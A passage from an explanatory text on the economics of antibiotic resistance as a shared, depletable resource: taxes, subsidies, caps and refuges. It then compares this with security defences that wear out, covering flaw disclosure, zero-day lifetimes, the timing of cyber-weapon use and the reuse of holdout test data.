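For this reason, Eswaran and Gallini suggest using patents mainly to control how firms sell antibiotics. Where sales do not pay for the research, they recommend prizes or subsidies that do not depend on sales. A scheme introduced by Britain's National Health Service in 2024 separates payment from sales more completely, by paying companies a fixed annual fee for an antibiotic however much doctors prescribe. Jia and Ma point out that such a fee removes a monopolist's reason to overcharge, but also its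 reason to conserve the drug, so the health service has to limit use itself.

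## How could users be made to count the cost of resistance?

Economists usually recommend correcting an externality with a tax equal to the harm that the user ignores, called a Pigouvian tax. In the earlier example of a course that sells for $5 and has a $3 user cost, a $3 tax would raise the price to the planner's $8. Governments can also limit use directly, as some have done with crops that make their own insecticide. For antibiotics, either approach requires an estimate of what one more treatment costs other people, and published estimates range from a few cents to tens of dollars.

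### A tax that can become a subsidy

Treating a contagious patient protects other people from infection, so the right charge is the user cost minus the value of the infections prevented. If each course in the example prevents $4 worth of illness in others, the $3 charge becomes a $1 subsidy. For a bladder infection, which rarely spreads between people, the charge stays close to $3. The same pill would therefore need different charges for different illnesses.

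In Nkuiya and Herrmann's open-access model, the right charge equals the part of the planner's condition that buyers ignore:

charge = w·r·[μ(1 − w)/I + φ]

As before, μ is the user cost per unit of effectiveness, and φ, which is negative, is the value of one more infection. The charge usually starts as a tax, but becomes a subsidy once the drug is nearly exhausted and μ is close to zero. In the earlier case where the drug works in 15% of infections and costs 0.2*r*, the planner would pay 0.11*r*, more than half the price.

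If resistance has a fitness cost, the charge can settle at a constant level. Patients buy the sustainable amount of treatment only when the price is w(r − Δ), where Δ is the fitness cost. To hold effectiveness at *w*, the charge therefore has to be

long-run charge = w(r − Δ) − c

where *c* is the cost of making the drug. The table applies this to the planner's steady states from the earlier comparison with open access, where *r* is 0.3 and Δ is 0.02.

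| Interest rate per period | Unit cost of the drug | Effectiveness the planner wants | Price that maintains it | Charge as a share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.059 | 41% subsidy |
| 0.5% | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.143 | 5% subsidy |
| 0.5% | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.118 | 18% tax |
| 0.025% | 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.269 | 169% tax |

The last row has the most realistic interest rate for a short infection, so the model supports a large tax there. The tax would not need constant adjustment once effectiveness reached its target. If effectiveness then fell, fewer patients would think the drug worth its price, and effectiveness would recover.

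Insurance complicates this, because the formula uses the price patients pay. If an insurer covers 90% of a drug that costs 0.10, the patient pays 0.01, and the extra charge to the patient has to be about 0.26 instead of 0.17. A tax that the insurer absorbs would not change what the patient does.

Herrmann and Nkuiya designed a tax and subsidy scheme of this kind for related drugs that share one stock of effectiveness. In their model without a fitness cost, a stronger drug, meaning one that speeds recovery more, depletes the stock faster and prevents more infections, both in the same proportion. The scheme therefore taxes the stronger drug more at first and subsidizes it more later. With the strengths in their earlier simulation, 0.17 and 0.154, the difference is about 10%.

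A patent holder needs to face a different charge than generic producers do. Herrmann and colleagues propose charging the patent holder an amount that varies with time and the state of the stock. In the earlier example of a monopolist facing patients who would pay between $0 and $11, a firm that counts the $3 user cost charges $9.50, although the right price is $8. A subsidy of $3 a course would bring the price down to $8. When the patent expires and competition drives the price to $5, the government would have to replace the subsidy with a $3 tax. Most legislatures would find it hard to justify subsidising a drug company and then taxing its cheaper competitors.

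### What does a prescription cost other people?

Michaelidis, Fine and colleagues (2016), in *The hidden societal cost of antibiotic resistance per antibiotic prescribed*, estimated that resistance costs $13 for each prescription outside hospitals in the United States. About $9 of this is for hospital care, and the other $4 is for more expensive drugs and hospital programmes to improve prescribing. For the hospital care figure, they started from an estimate that resistant infections cost US hospitals $41 billion a year and assumed that 35% of this was due to resistance, since a susceptible infection would also have needed treatment. They then assigned 20% of that cost to human use, because animals receive the other 80% of antibiotics by weight, and 80% of the human share to prescriptions outside hospitals. This left $2.3 billion to divide among 263 million prescriptions.

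The result depends heavily on how much antibiotic use on farms contributes to resistance in people. Michaelidis and colleagues assumed that a kilogram of antibiotics given to animals does as much harm as a kilogram given to people. If it does a third as much, the hospital part of the estimate rises from $9 to about $19, and if it does none, to about $44. Varying this and other assumptions gave a range of $3 to $95.

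*Enumerating the economic cost of antimicrobial resistance per antibiotic consumed* (Shrestha, Cooper and colleagues, 2018) estimated the cost of resistance separately for different drug classes in Thailand and the United States. For each of five kinds of resistant bacteria, the researchers added the extra cost of treatment to the production lost through early deaths. They multiplied the total by the correlation between antibiotic use and resistance across 44 countries, then divided it by the number of doses of the drugs thought to cause that resistance. The table shows some of their results per course.

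| Drug class | Thailand | Range | United States | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinolones | $19.50 | $5.50–60.00 | $17.40 | $2.10–51.20 |
| Broad-spectrum penicillins | $10.40 | $2.90–32.20 | $9.30 | $1.10–27.40 |
| Narrow-spectrum penicillins | $2.80 | $0.40–7.60 | $18.60 | $2.20–54.90 |
| Carbapenems | $12.80 | $3.90–40.10 | $2.70 | $0.40–7.60 |
| Macrolides | $0.30 | $0.00–0.80 | $1.70 | $0.20–5.00 |

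The figures in the US column would make poor tax rates, because the cost listed for a course of narrow-spectrum penicillin is seven times that for a carbapenem, a type of drug that hospitals reserve for infections resistant to others. Taxes at these rates would encourage doctors to use up the reserved drugs. Penicillin ranks higher because resistant *Staphylococcus aureus* causes most of the US cost, and Shrestha and colleagues assume that carbapenems do not contribute to resistance in that species. They also acknowledge that they count only the present burden of resistance, which leaves out what would happen if resistance to last-line drugs spread.

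Their use of the correlation is also hard to justify. A correlation of 0.37 measures how closely antibiotic use and resistance move together across countries. It does not mean that 37% of the cost is due to antibiotic use, or that a 1% fall in use would reduce the cost by 0.37%.

Other estimates are higher still. Shrestha and colleagues cite Elbasha, who put the cost of resistance at $35 per course of amoxicillin in the United States, at 2003 prices, and Kaier and Frank, who put it at €15 per day's dose of a third-generation cephalosporin in a German hospital.

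Most of these methods calculate the average cost of resistance across all the antibiotics people take, but a tax should reflect the harm from one more course. Singer and colleagues come closer to this with their estimate that 10% less use would mean 38,000 fewer deaths a year. People worldwide take roughly 40 billion daily doses a year, so a 10% cut is 4 billion doses, or one death avoided for every 105,000 doses. *Quantifying the economic cost of antibiotic resistance* (Jit, Ng and colleagues, 2020) notes that Phelps valued an avoided death at $1 million. At that value, a day's dose costs others about $9.50 and a week's course about $67. At $100,000 a death, the week's course costs them less than $7.

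This calculation counts only deaths and has the weaknesses of a comparison between countries. But it suggests that the older estimates may be too low for rich countries, which usually value a life at several million dollars. CIDRAP's *Drug-resistant infections linked to $3.5 trillion in global economic losses in 2021* reports a far larger total than the totals used in those estimates. Spread over 40 billion daily doses, it comes to nearly $90 a dose, although farm use must account for some of the losses, and some might have occurred even if the infections had been susceptible.

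Jit and colleagues reviewed 110 studies of the cost of resistance and found errors that overstate it and others that understate it. Patients who stay in hospital longer have more time to catch a resistant infection, so a simple comparison overstates how much resistance lengthens their stay. Most of the studies also count only the hospital's own costs and don't project future ones. No study had estimated the loss if surgery and chemotherapy became too dangerous to perform.

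These figures are estimates of the user cost. None of them subtracts the value of the infections that treatment prevents, so the right tax on treating a contagious disease would be lower.

### Testing a tax of 77.5 cents

Jana (2026), in *Antimicrobial resistance as an economic externality*, used a dynamic model and European data to calculate that the best level of antibiotic use is about 8.6% below the current level. Jana also calculated that a tax of about $0.775 a dose could help achieve this reduction if governments spent the revenue on diagnostic tests and better prescribing.

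A tax of $0.775 a dose and a reduction in use of only 8.6% are hard to reconcile with evidence on how buyers respond to prices. Medical Xpress (2024) describes a model based on ten years of monthly sales from UK pharmacies, in which a 20% tax on all antibiotics reduces their use by 12.7%. At that rate of response, a tax of about 13.5% would reduce use by 8.6%, and $0.775 would be a 13.5% tax only if a dose cost about $5.70. Common antibiotics are much cheaper. Michaelidis and colleagues put a course of penicillin at $10, which is 50 cents a dose if it contains 20 doses, so the tax would more than double its price. Either use would fall by far more than 8.6%, or buyers must be much less sensitive to price than in the UK model.

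The tax also depends on how long the damage lasts and how heavily the planner discounts it. In the earlier example, a course reduces the value of later treatment by 15 cents a year. If the loss is permanent, the user cost is $3 at 5% interest and $15 at 1%. If the loss shrinks by 20% a year as effectiveness recovers, the user cost at 5% interest is 60 cents. Each of these assumptions is defensible for some drug and bacterium, but the choice among them can change the user cost by a factor of 25, so no such model can justify stating the tax to a tenth of a cent.

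The recommended cut looks small given that Michaelidis and colleagues assume 30% of US prescriptions outside hospitals are inappropriate. A planner who could identify those prescriptions would stop them all. A tax on every dose also discourages useful prescriptions, so the cut it aims for has to be much smaller. Diagnostic tests can distinguish the two, which is a good reason to spend the tax revenue on them.

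### Taxes that steer doctors between drugs

A tax can also change which antibiotic people take. In the UK model, the 20% tax on all antibiotics reduces the use of the most problematic broad-spectrum drugs by 29.4%, more than twice the overall fall. These drugs, which act against many kinds of bacteria, are co-amoxiclav, the quinolones and the cephalosporins. A likely reason is that a percentage tax adds more to the price of an expensive drug, so buyers switch to cheaper ones. If broad-spectrum drugs do more damage, a higher tax on them would better reflect the costs. Michaelidis and colleagues assumed that a broad-spectrum prescription does twice as much harm as a narrow-spectrum one, and estimated the cost at $17 per broad-spectrum prescription and $9 per narrow-spectrum one.

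The size of this response is uncertain. Patients in England pay a flat charge or nothing, whatever the drug costs, so a tax could influence the choice of drug only through doctors and their budgets. Dubois and Gökkoca (2025), in *Antibiotic Demand in the Presence of Antimicrobial Resistance*, point out that the UK model also leaves out the effect of resistance on demand. They studied prescriptions for bladder infections in France from 2002 to 2019 and found that doctors switch away from drugs as resistance to them rises. However, doctors appear to rely on the previous year's published resistance rather than forecasting the current year's.

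Dubois and Gökkoca simulated two rules as alternatives to a tax. Banning fluoroquinolones for bladder infections reduces resistance, but some doctors switch to other broad-spectrum drugs, and patients and doctors lose an option they value. Reducing the use of fluoroquinolones in animals also lowers resistance in people. Doctors then prescribe more of these drugs because they work better, and patients benefit. The comparison does not include the cost to farmers, but it suggests looking first at uses of antibiotics where the benefit is small.

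Economists have proposed taxes for farms too. *Antimicrobial sensitivity* bases the tax on the cost of developing replacement drugs, which avoids having to estimate the harm from resistance. The resulting tax is €29 to €287 per kilogram, or 9% to 86% of the average price. The method assumes that a replacement can be found. It also ignores the benefit to neighbours when a farmer treats a contagious disease. Delmond and Ahmed include this benefit in their model in *Optimal Antimicrobial Use under Countervailing Externalities*. Farmers may treat too little because they rely on their neighbours to control the disease, but Delmond and Ahmed find a strong potential for overuse when farmers ignore resistance.

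Since 2018, Japan's health insurance system has paid clinics an extra ¥800 (about $7 at the time) when a doctor sees a young child with a cold or diarrhoea, explains why antibiotics are unnecessary and does not prescribe any. A doctor who prescribes gives up the ¥800, so the payment affects that decision in the same way as an ¥800 tax. *Japan's bold experiment to curb antibiotic misuse has been a huge success* (Lanese, 2026) reports that the policy has worked well. Unlike a tax, the payment costs the insurer money and makes such visits more profitable, but it doesn't raise the price of antibiotics for a child who needs them.

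### A cap needs a subsidy as well

Competing providers in Albert's model prescribe as often as the rules allow, so a regulator can control prescribing by capping it at the planner's preferred rate. The cap is not always enough, because patients stop paying for visits once the drug works too rarely, even if treating them would protect others. Albert shows that a cap plus a patient subsidy can reproduce the planner's choice exactly.

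For example, suppose a visit costs $100, patients value the provider's other services at up to $80, and a fully effective antibiotic is worth another $100. When the drug works in only 10% of infections, a prescription is worth $10, so a visit is worth at most $90 and patients stay at home. A $10 subsidy can bring in the patients who value the other services most, but no limit on providers can. If the provider may give the drug to only half of its patients, a visit is worth at most $85 on average and the subsidy has to be $15.

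The cap would also have to change with the levels of infection and resistance. In Albert's simulation, the planner's best prescribing rate is usually either zero or 100%, and it switches repeatedly between the two. No health service could run such a policy for a serious infection. Albert's alternative is a constant cap. In one example, the best constant cap allows treatment of 72% of infected people, which is above the sustainable fraction of 67%, so the drug still slowly loses its effectiveness.

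*From discovery to preparedness*, a 2026 article, extends the idea of a cap to the whole world. It proposes a "Global Efficacy Budget", a negotiated, time-limited allowance of antibiotics measured in daily doses per 1,000 people, with a separate measure for animals. The article presents this as a concept, not a working scheme. The hardest part would probably be dividing the allowance. Basing it on current use would give the most to the countries that already use the most, while equal shares per person would not account for some countries having far more bacterial disease.

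### Refuges for susceptible insects

Farmers have had to help keep insect pests susceptible since 1996, when they began to grow cotton and maize with genes from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt). The plants make proteins that kill certain insects. To slow resistance, the US Environmental Protection Agency required growers to plant a refuge of ordinary crops where susceptible insects could survive. For maize in the Midwest, the refuge had to be 20% of the crop for varieties with one toxin and later 5% for many varieties with several.

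The method relies on the genetics of resistance. In many pests, an insect survives on Bt plants only if it inherits a resistance gene from both parents. The few that do are likely to mate with the many susceptible insects from the refuge, and their offspring carry one copy of the gene and die on Bt plants. Let *p* be the share of gene copies that confer resistance and ρ the share of land in the refuge. In the next generation the share is

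p′ = [ρp + (1 − ρ)p²] / [ρ + (1 − ρ)p²]

If one gene copy in 1,000 confers resistance, that share takes about 60 generations to reach half with a 5% refuge and about 260 with a 20% refuge. Without a refuge, it takes one generation, because only fully resistant insects survive to breed.

Tabashnik, Fabrick and Carrière (2023), in *Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Transgenic Bt Crops*, examined field results for 73 combinations of pest, toxin and country. By 2020 resistance had made the Bt crop less effective in 26 of them, up from 3 in 2005. Another 17 showed early signs of resistance, and 30 showed no loss of susceptibility. Abundant refuges were among the conditions expected to favour lasting susceptibility.

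The pink bollworm, a cotton pest, remained susceptible in Arizona, where most farmers planted refuges, and a later programme that also released sterile moths helped to eliminate it from US cotton. In India, where refuges were required but few farmers planted them, the insect became resistant to both toxins in the crop. Chinese farmers were not told to plant refuges, but they created them by sowing cheap second-generation hybrid seed, a quarter of which grew into plants without the toxin. Resistance there had begun to rise, but it fell again. These countries differed in other ways too, but the contrast suggests that a rule works best when following it costs the user little. US seed companies now sell some maize seed with the refuge already mixed in, so farmers who sow it plant a refuge automatically.

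The antibiotic equivalent of a refuge is a group of people who do not take the drugs, and it would be much less effective. Bacteria multiply by dividing, so a resistant bacterium does not lose its resistance by breeding with susceptible neighbours. In the SIS model without a fitness cost, leaving half of patients untreated only doubles the time a drug lasts. Untreated patients may also lose much more than a farmer with a damaged refuge, who loses income that a government could replace.

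### Is it fair to tax a sick person?

In *Antibiotic resistance as a tragedy of the commons* (2019), the philosopher Alberto Giubilini argues on ethical grounds for a tax on antibiotics taken by otherwise healthy people for minor infections that would clear up by themselves. Such a patient gets a small private benefit but uses up some of the antibiotic effectiveness that others may need to survive. Giubilini argues that the patient therefore owes society compensation, and that a tax is a fair way to collect it.

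Unlike the economic argument, the ethical argument restricts how the revenue can be spent. A Pigouvian tax improves efficiency even if the government wastes the revenue, as long as the tax deters the right treatments. Compensation has to benefit the people who lose, mostly future patients, so the revenue would have to pay for things like new drugs and infection control. The ethical argument also covers fewer treatments, since a patient with pneumonia depletes the same stock but owes nothing under it. Applying the tax only to minor infections would be difficult, because doctors often cannot tell at the first visit which infections will stay minor, and patients would have a reason to exaggerate their symptoms.

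The main objection to a tax is that it falls hardest on the poor. Jit and colleagues note that demand for antibiotics changes relatively little with income, so a tax takes a larger share of a poor household's money. They suggest using the revenue to pay for healthcare and for measures that prevent infection. That would help on average, but not for a patient who could not afford the drug when they needed it.

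The objection is stronger in countries where many people lack antibiotics, because the tax might be wrong even on efficiency grounds. Singer and colleagues estimate that using 10% less antibiotics in sub-Saharan Africa would prevent only 0.34% of deaths from bacterial disease. If the cut left enough people untreated to raise those deaths by more than 0.34%, it would cause more deaths than it prevented. A general tax there would be very hard to defend. A tax limited to rich countries, or to farm use, avoids most of this problem.

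### Is effectiveness a single commons?

A tax needs a government to collect it, but resistant bacteria cross borders and no world government exists. Users can sometimes manage a shared resource themselves, as in Törbel. The lasting arrangements that Ostrom studied had clear boundaries and rules that suited local conditions, and most users had a say in changing those rules. Users or people answerable to them monitored use, and penalties started small and grew with repeated offences. Users had cheap ways to settle disputes, the state respected their right to organise, and large systems were built from smaller ones.

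A hospital can meet most of Ostrom's conditions. It knows who its prescribers are and what they prescribe, and its doctors can agree on rules and review one another's decisions. It is harder to draw a boundary around a city or country, since travellers and food bring in bacteria from elsewhere. Local restraint may still bring local benefits. Albert reports that Nashville began a campaign against unnecessary antibiotics in 2001, and that serious penicillin-resistant pneumococcal infections fell there between 2003 and 2009 while they rose in Baltimore. Two cities are too few to show that the campaign was responsible. Globally, the users are too many and too unequal for Ostrom's conditions to apply directly.

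Weldon's 2024 analysis divides resistance into nine collective action problems. This matters because a remedy for one kind of failure to cooperate may not work for another. A doctor who prescribes too readily takes too much from a shared stock, which a tax or cap can discourage. But a tax on pills does nothing about a country that contributes too little to its neighbours' health by not building sewers or tracking resistant infections. The stock model includes sanitation only as a lower transmission rate and leaves out the question of who pays for it. Later work by Weldon, Liddell and Outterson, summarised in Global Strategy Lab's *How Can Environmental Governance Help Us Tackle Antimicrobial Resistance*, still treats resistance as a shared resource problem at its core, so the two descriptions are compatible.

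The Center for Global Development, a think tank, likewise describes several market failures, including weak rewards for innovation, poor access, too little infection control and the harm from farming. It also counts the insurance value of antibiotics. A hospital with a working reserve drug is safer even in a year when no patient needs it. Most of the models include only the value of treatments that patients receive. If there were a 1% chance each year of an outbreak in which a reserve drug would save 100,000 lives, keeping the drug effective would save an average of 1,000 lives a year, but a model based on typical years would put the value of doing so at zero.

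Ashfield, Naga and colleagues (2026), in *Antimicrobial effectiveness within a new paradigm of infrastructure*, compare effectiveness to systems such as roads, which other activities depend on. They describe it as something people need to conserve through careful use and renew through innovation, and they treat poor access as part of the same problem. Surgeons replace hips and oncologists give chemotherapy partly because they can rely on antibiotics if an infection follows. Laxminarayan and Brown's value of a cure excludes the value of operations that would not take place without that assurance, so their user cost is too low if resistance threatens those operations.

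Treating effectiveness as infrastructure also changes who should pay. Governments often finance roads from general taxation because wide use benefits the whole economy, whereas a Pigouvian tax is meant to discourage use. A government could reasonably do both for antibiotics, paying for research and access from general revenue while charging for treatments that do more harm than good. The comparison with roads is weakest on renewal. A highway agency knows roughly what resurfacing costs and can order it when needed, but no one can be sure that another billion dollars will produce a new class of antibiotic.

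## Do defences against human attackers wear out in the same way?

A new spam filter that catches nearly all junk mail may catch far less a year later, because senders learn what it blocks and write something else. This decline resembles the spread of antibiotic resistance, except that spammers adapt deliberately, whereas resistant bacteria are the ones that happened to survive. Spammers can study the filter, change their methods overnight and tell other spammers. The filter's owner can respond just as deliberately.

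### Four premises

A model that treats a defence as a shared, depletable stock rests on four assumptions. Using the defence has to make it less effective, since otherwise using it less would not preserve it. The loss has to last, or there is no future harm to count. Other people have to depend on the same defence, because a sole user would bear the whole loss and so have good reason to plan for it. Repair has to be expensive, because an owner who could restore the defence cheaply would not need to ration it.

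Defences against human attackers do not always wear out with use. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) compares a high wall with a pit covered in leaves. Attackers can see the wall and judge its strength from far away, but this does not make it any lower. The pit works well against the first trespasser but badly against later ones, who have heard about it. Using a defence therefore weakens it mainly when it depends on something attackers do not yet know.

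Trespassers don't forget what they learn about the pit, but that knowledge applies only to that pit. The owner can fill it in and dig another somewhere else, and Swire notes that moving the pits unpredictably makes every attack resemble a first attack. The nearest medical equivalent is altering a drug's molecule so that it escapes resistance, which takes years and may not work.

If trespassers discover a pit that protects one house, other houses are no less safe. But if a million homes have the same lock, a method that opens one opens them all, and each new owner gives burglars more reason to study it. The same is true of mass-market software. Some systems are also much harder to repair than others. The research organisation RAND reported that minor software updates arrive every 20 days on average for mobile phones, but only every 178 days for industrial control systems.

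A defence can be used heavily without wearing out, as encryption shows. The RSA encryption method is public, and mathematicians have attacked it since its invention. Each user has a separate secret key, so a thief who steals one person's key learns nothing about anyone else's. Swire points out that the method would become weak if mathematicians learned to factor very large numbers. Every key would then be at risk at once, however little it had been used, so rationing encrypted messages would not have kept the method secure.

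### Three meanings of use

"Using" a defence can mean putting it in place, telling people how it works, or having someone attack it. These can happen separately and reveal different things.

| Event | What attackers may learn | What defenders may learn |
|---|---|---|
| Deploying the defence | Often nothing until they test it | Whether it gets in the way of ordinary users |
| Disclosing how it works | Where to look for weaknesses | Weaknesses that outside experts find |
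| Having it attacked | Which methods fail and which succeed | Which methods attackers are trying |

An antibiotic meets bacteria as soon as a patient takes it, so deployment and attack are almost the same event. Publishing the drug's formula does not help bacteria to resist it, so disclosure does not have to be counted. The treated fraction can therefore represent use as a whole. One number may not be enough to measure the use of a defence against people, because deployment, attack and disclosure can happen separately. A hidden camera can film burglars every week for years without their learning where it is, and then lose its value when its owner publishes the pictures.

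Disclosure can help attackers, defenders or both. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, sorts cases by how much it helps each. Revealing a minefield mostly helps attackers, while publishing an encryption method mostly helps defenders because experts find its mistakes. Announcing a flaw in widely used software helps both, since users need to hear about a repair before they can install it.

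In that last case, attackers and defenders race each other. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that full public disclosure of flaws accelerated the spread of attacks compared with limited disclosure. Many users are slow to repair their systems. *Timing of cyber conflict*, a 2014 paper on cyber weapons, cites a study in which about 30% of published flaws still had no patch (a software repair) after a month.

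Attackers now need less information to find a flaw. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes someone whose AI agents found a flaw in open-source software before the public patch was available, with only a rough idea of what the flaw concerned. If a rumour is enough, telling a few trusted people first uses up much of the secrecy that this policy is meant to protect.

### Copying and learning

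A resistant strain spreads from person to person, so its share of infections grows gradually even when doctors treat everyone. Attackers, by contrast, can share a method as fast as they can send a message. Swire gives the example of video games, where players post ways past each obstacle almost as soon as a game is released. A defence can therefore go from blocking nearly everything to blocking very little without the slow early decline of the antibiotic curve.

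Attackers do not always share what they know. *A Strategic Analysis of Information Sharing Among Cyber Hackers* uses game theory to model two hackers attacking the same firm. Each wants information about the firm's weaknesses, but sharing it helps a rival. People who attack for reputation have more reason to publish than people who attack for money, so knowledge of the same flaw may spread in days or stay with one group for years.

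The average time between the disclosure of a flaw and the first detected attack fell from almost two months in 2024 to 21.5 days in 2025 and minus eight hours by 23 July 2026, according to Zero Day Clock project figures reported by IT Brief New Zealand. The negative figure means that, on average, the first attack came before disclosure. More than 80% of the attacks exploited flaws that were not yet public, so disclosure can't have alerted those attackers. The figures cover only flaws that somebody attacked, so they do not show how many others stayed safe because nobody disclosed them.

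Defenders learn too. In Swire's example, when trespassers begin to probe the ground with sticks, the owner replaces the leaves with a cover that supports a stick but not a person. Attacks make the surviving defences more sophisticated, but a failed course of penicillin doesn't improve the drug; at most, doctors learn to use something else.

Attackers and defenders do not learn equally easily, though. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* describes an argument that a defender has to work much harder than a dedicated attacker, who needs only one way in. It also cites work showing that testing a large system soon brings diminishing returns, once testers have removed the obvious mistakes. In a reply to Shostack (2004), Swire conceded that there is no good way to measure how much attackers learn from each attempt, adding that surveillance was the one clear area where everything depended on keeping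 methods secret.

### When to use a weapon that may work only once

*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models when to use a resource if using it may destroy it. The roles are reversed, with the attacker holding the stock, a secret way into a target's computers, and the target as the opponent who learns. Once the target notices an attack, it can repair the flaw.

They describe the weapon by two probabilities. Stealth, *S*, is the chance that it will still work next year if its owner uses it now. Persistence, *P*, is the chance that it will still work next year if its owner does not. Each year the owner sees how much is at stake and decides whether to use it. Let *q* be the chance that the stakes are high enough, *G* the average gain when they are, and δ the value today of a dollar next year. The weapon's value, *V*, is then

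V = q(G + δSV) + (1 − q)δPV

The first term covers years in which the owner uses the weapon and the second covers years of waiting. Solving for *V* gives

V = qG / [1 − δP + qδ(P − S)]

The best rule is to use the weapon when the gain is at least δ(P − S)V. This threshold is the weapon's value next year multiplied by how much using it now reduces its chance of surviving until then. It is a user cost, although Axelrod and Iliev do not use the term.

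Suppose the stakes are equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6, and δ is 0.9. With a persistence of 0.8 and a stealth of 0.4, the weapon is worth 5.77. The user cost is 0.9 × 0.4 × 5.77, or about 2.1, so the owner should use it when the stakes are 3 or more. The table gives this and other cases from their calculations.

| Persistence | Stealth | Lowest stakes that justify use | Value of the weapon |
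|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1 | 3.66 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 3 | 4.29 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 3 | 5.77 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 2 | 7.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 12.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 4 | 7.69 |

Stealth and persistence both make the weapon more valuable, but stealth favours using it sooner and persistence favours waiting. If use carries no extra risk, as in the fifth row, the user cost is zero and the owner should use the weapon every year. If the weapon would last indefinitely when unused, the owner does better to wait for higher stakes. Rare but very large stakes also favour waiting. If the six possible stakes were 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the owner in the worked example should wait for stakes of at least 8, the fourth-lowest level instead of the third.

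Persistence below 1 has no equivalent in the antibiotic models. An unused antibiotic keeps its effectiveness or regains some, except for losses to cross-resistance. A secret software flaw, however, can disappear while its owner waits, because somebody else finds it or the software changes. Axelrod and Iliev infer that when more people search for flaws, persistence falls and owners use their weapons sooner. Firms under open access also use a resource sooner because, like the weapon's owner, they can't count on keeping what they save.

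Axelrod and Iliev's case histories support the model only weakly. Stuxnet, a computer worm, temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. It relied on four undisclosed flaws, which made its persistence low, and its designers made it stealthy, so early use was the best choice under the model. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that it was apparently used early, but they judge its stealth and persistence partly from what became known afterwards. To explain why China's army spied on foreign companies when the stakes were moderate, they suggest either low persistence or high stealth. With that much freedom, the model could fit almost any timing.

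One case does not fit the model. China supplied 97% of world exports of rare-earth materials, which electronics makers need. In 2010 it stopped exporting them after Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler, and Japan released him within three days. Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere. Axelrod and Iliev think China should have saved this power for a more important dispute, since it would have lasted for years if unused and was easy to notice once used.

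The model also implies that a quiet year is poor evidence that a system is secure, because an attacker may be holding a working method in reserve. Bacteria cannot hold back in this way. A resistant infection survives treatment whether or not much is at stake, and laboratory tests can measure resistance before it does much damage.

### How long do secret flaws last?

The advice depends on how long software flaws last. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not know about or has not yet repaired. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied records from 2002 to 2016 of more than 200 programs that exploited such flaws. They estimated that the flaws lasted an average of 6.9 years after discovery. A quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. None of the characteristics they examined predicted which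 flaws would last.

They also found that outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of a given stockpile within a year. This implies a persistence of about 0.94 for one flaw. If flaws fail independently, a weapon that needs four, as Stuxnet did, would have only a 79% chance of lasting the year.

Other estimates give less support for waiting. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, examined more than 2,600 flaws and found that 12.7% had been found independently by more than one party. The rate ranged from 10.8% for the Chrome browser to 21.9% for the Android phone system. A practitioner quoted in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* put the average life closer to one year, with a maximum of three.

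This disagreement is large enough to change when the owner should use a weapon. Suppose that use halves a weapon's chance of surviving the year, and the stakes are again equally likely to be anything from 1 to 6. At Ablon and Bogart's 5.7%, the owner should wait for stakes of 3 or more. If the average life is one year and the risk is constant, an unused weapon has only about a 37% chance of surviving the year, and the owner should use it immediately, whatever the stakes.

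To protect the public, a government deciding whether to keep a flaw secret most needs to know how often its adversaries have found the same flaw and kept it secret too. If they have, its secrecy leaves its own citizens exposed in order to preserve a weapon its adversaries also have. Neither estimate directly measures how often this happens. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that Ablon and Bogart's data record how often flaws become public, and that the data are few and may be unusual.

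All of these figures also predate the large-scale use of AI to search for flaws. In *Introducing the Half-Day*, d'Antoine (2026) argues that a secret flaw in heavily searched software must now be assumed to have a shorter life, and so calls it a "half-day". Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. According to Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, Google found that the number of exploitations had almost doubled.

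This growth is consistent with Axelrod and Iliev's model, which predicts that attackers will use flaws earlier when more people are searching for them. But attacks would also increase if attackers had more flaws to choose from. Healey and Daniel (2026), in *After the Flood*, argue that the United States has to change how it decides which flaws to keep for its own operations. If flaws stayed secret for less time, the case for disclosure would be stronger, because a government gives up less by revealing a flaw that would soon have become public anyway.

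The owner of such weapons can either conserve them or keep buying replacements. RAND estimated that a US programme would need about $125 million to $375 million over five years to keep at least five working. The range is wide because it is uncertain how long flaws last and how complex the weapons would be.

### Wearing out a test

The clearest case of depletion through learning is the reuse of test data, which need not involve an enemy. A researcher who trains a program to make predictions usually sets some data aside, called a holdout, to check how accurate the program is on cases it has not seen. The first check is valid. If the researcher repeatedly adjusts the program in response to the results and checks it again on the same holdout, the program gradually comes to fit chance features of that data, and the measured accuracy becomes too high.

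In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this with random numbers. They created 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records, each with 10,000 attributes and a label chosen by a simulated coin toss, so no program could predict the label more than half the time. They selected the attributes that seemed related to the label in both sets, built a predictor from 500 of them and tested it on the same holdout records, where it appeared to be right more than 63% of the time.

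The holdout fits the premises of a depletion model quite well. Use causes the loss, because each answer gives the researcher information about the particular records. The loss lasts because later choices still depend on earlier answers. Competitors in a machine-learning contest often share one holdout, so one team's published results can influence everyone's next attempt. The usual remedy is to collect new data, which may be expensive.

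But the loss depends on what each answer reveals, and Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm, Thresholdout, that reveals less. The researcher can query the holdout only through the algorithm. When a result on the training data roughly agrees with the holdout, Thresholdout returns the training result, so the researcher learns only that the two agree. When they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout result with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget, *B*. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

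For *m* questions, an error of at most τ and a probability of failure of at most β, the number of holdout records needed is at most of the order of

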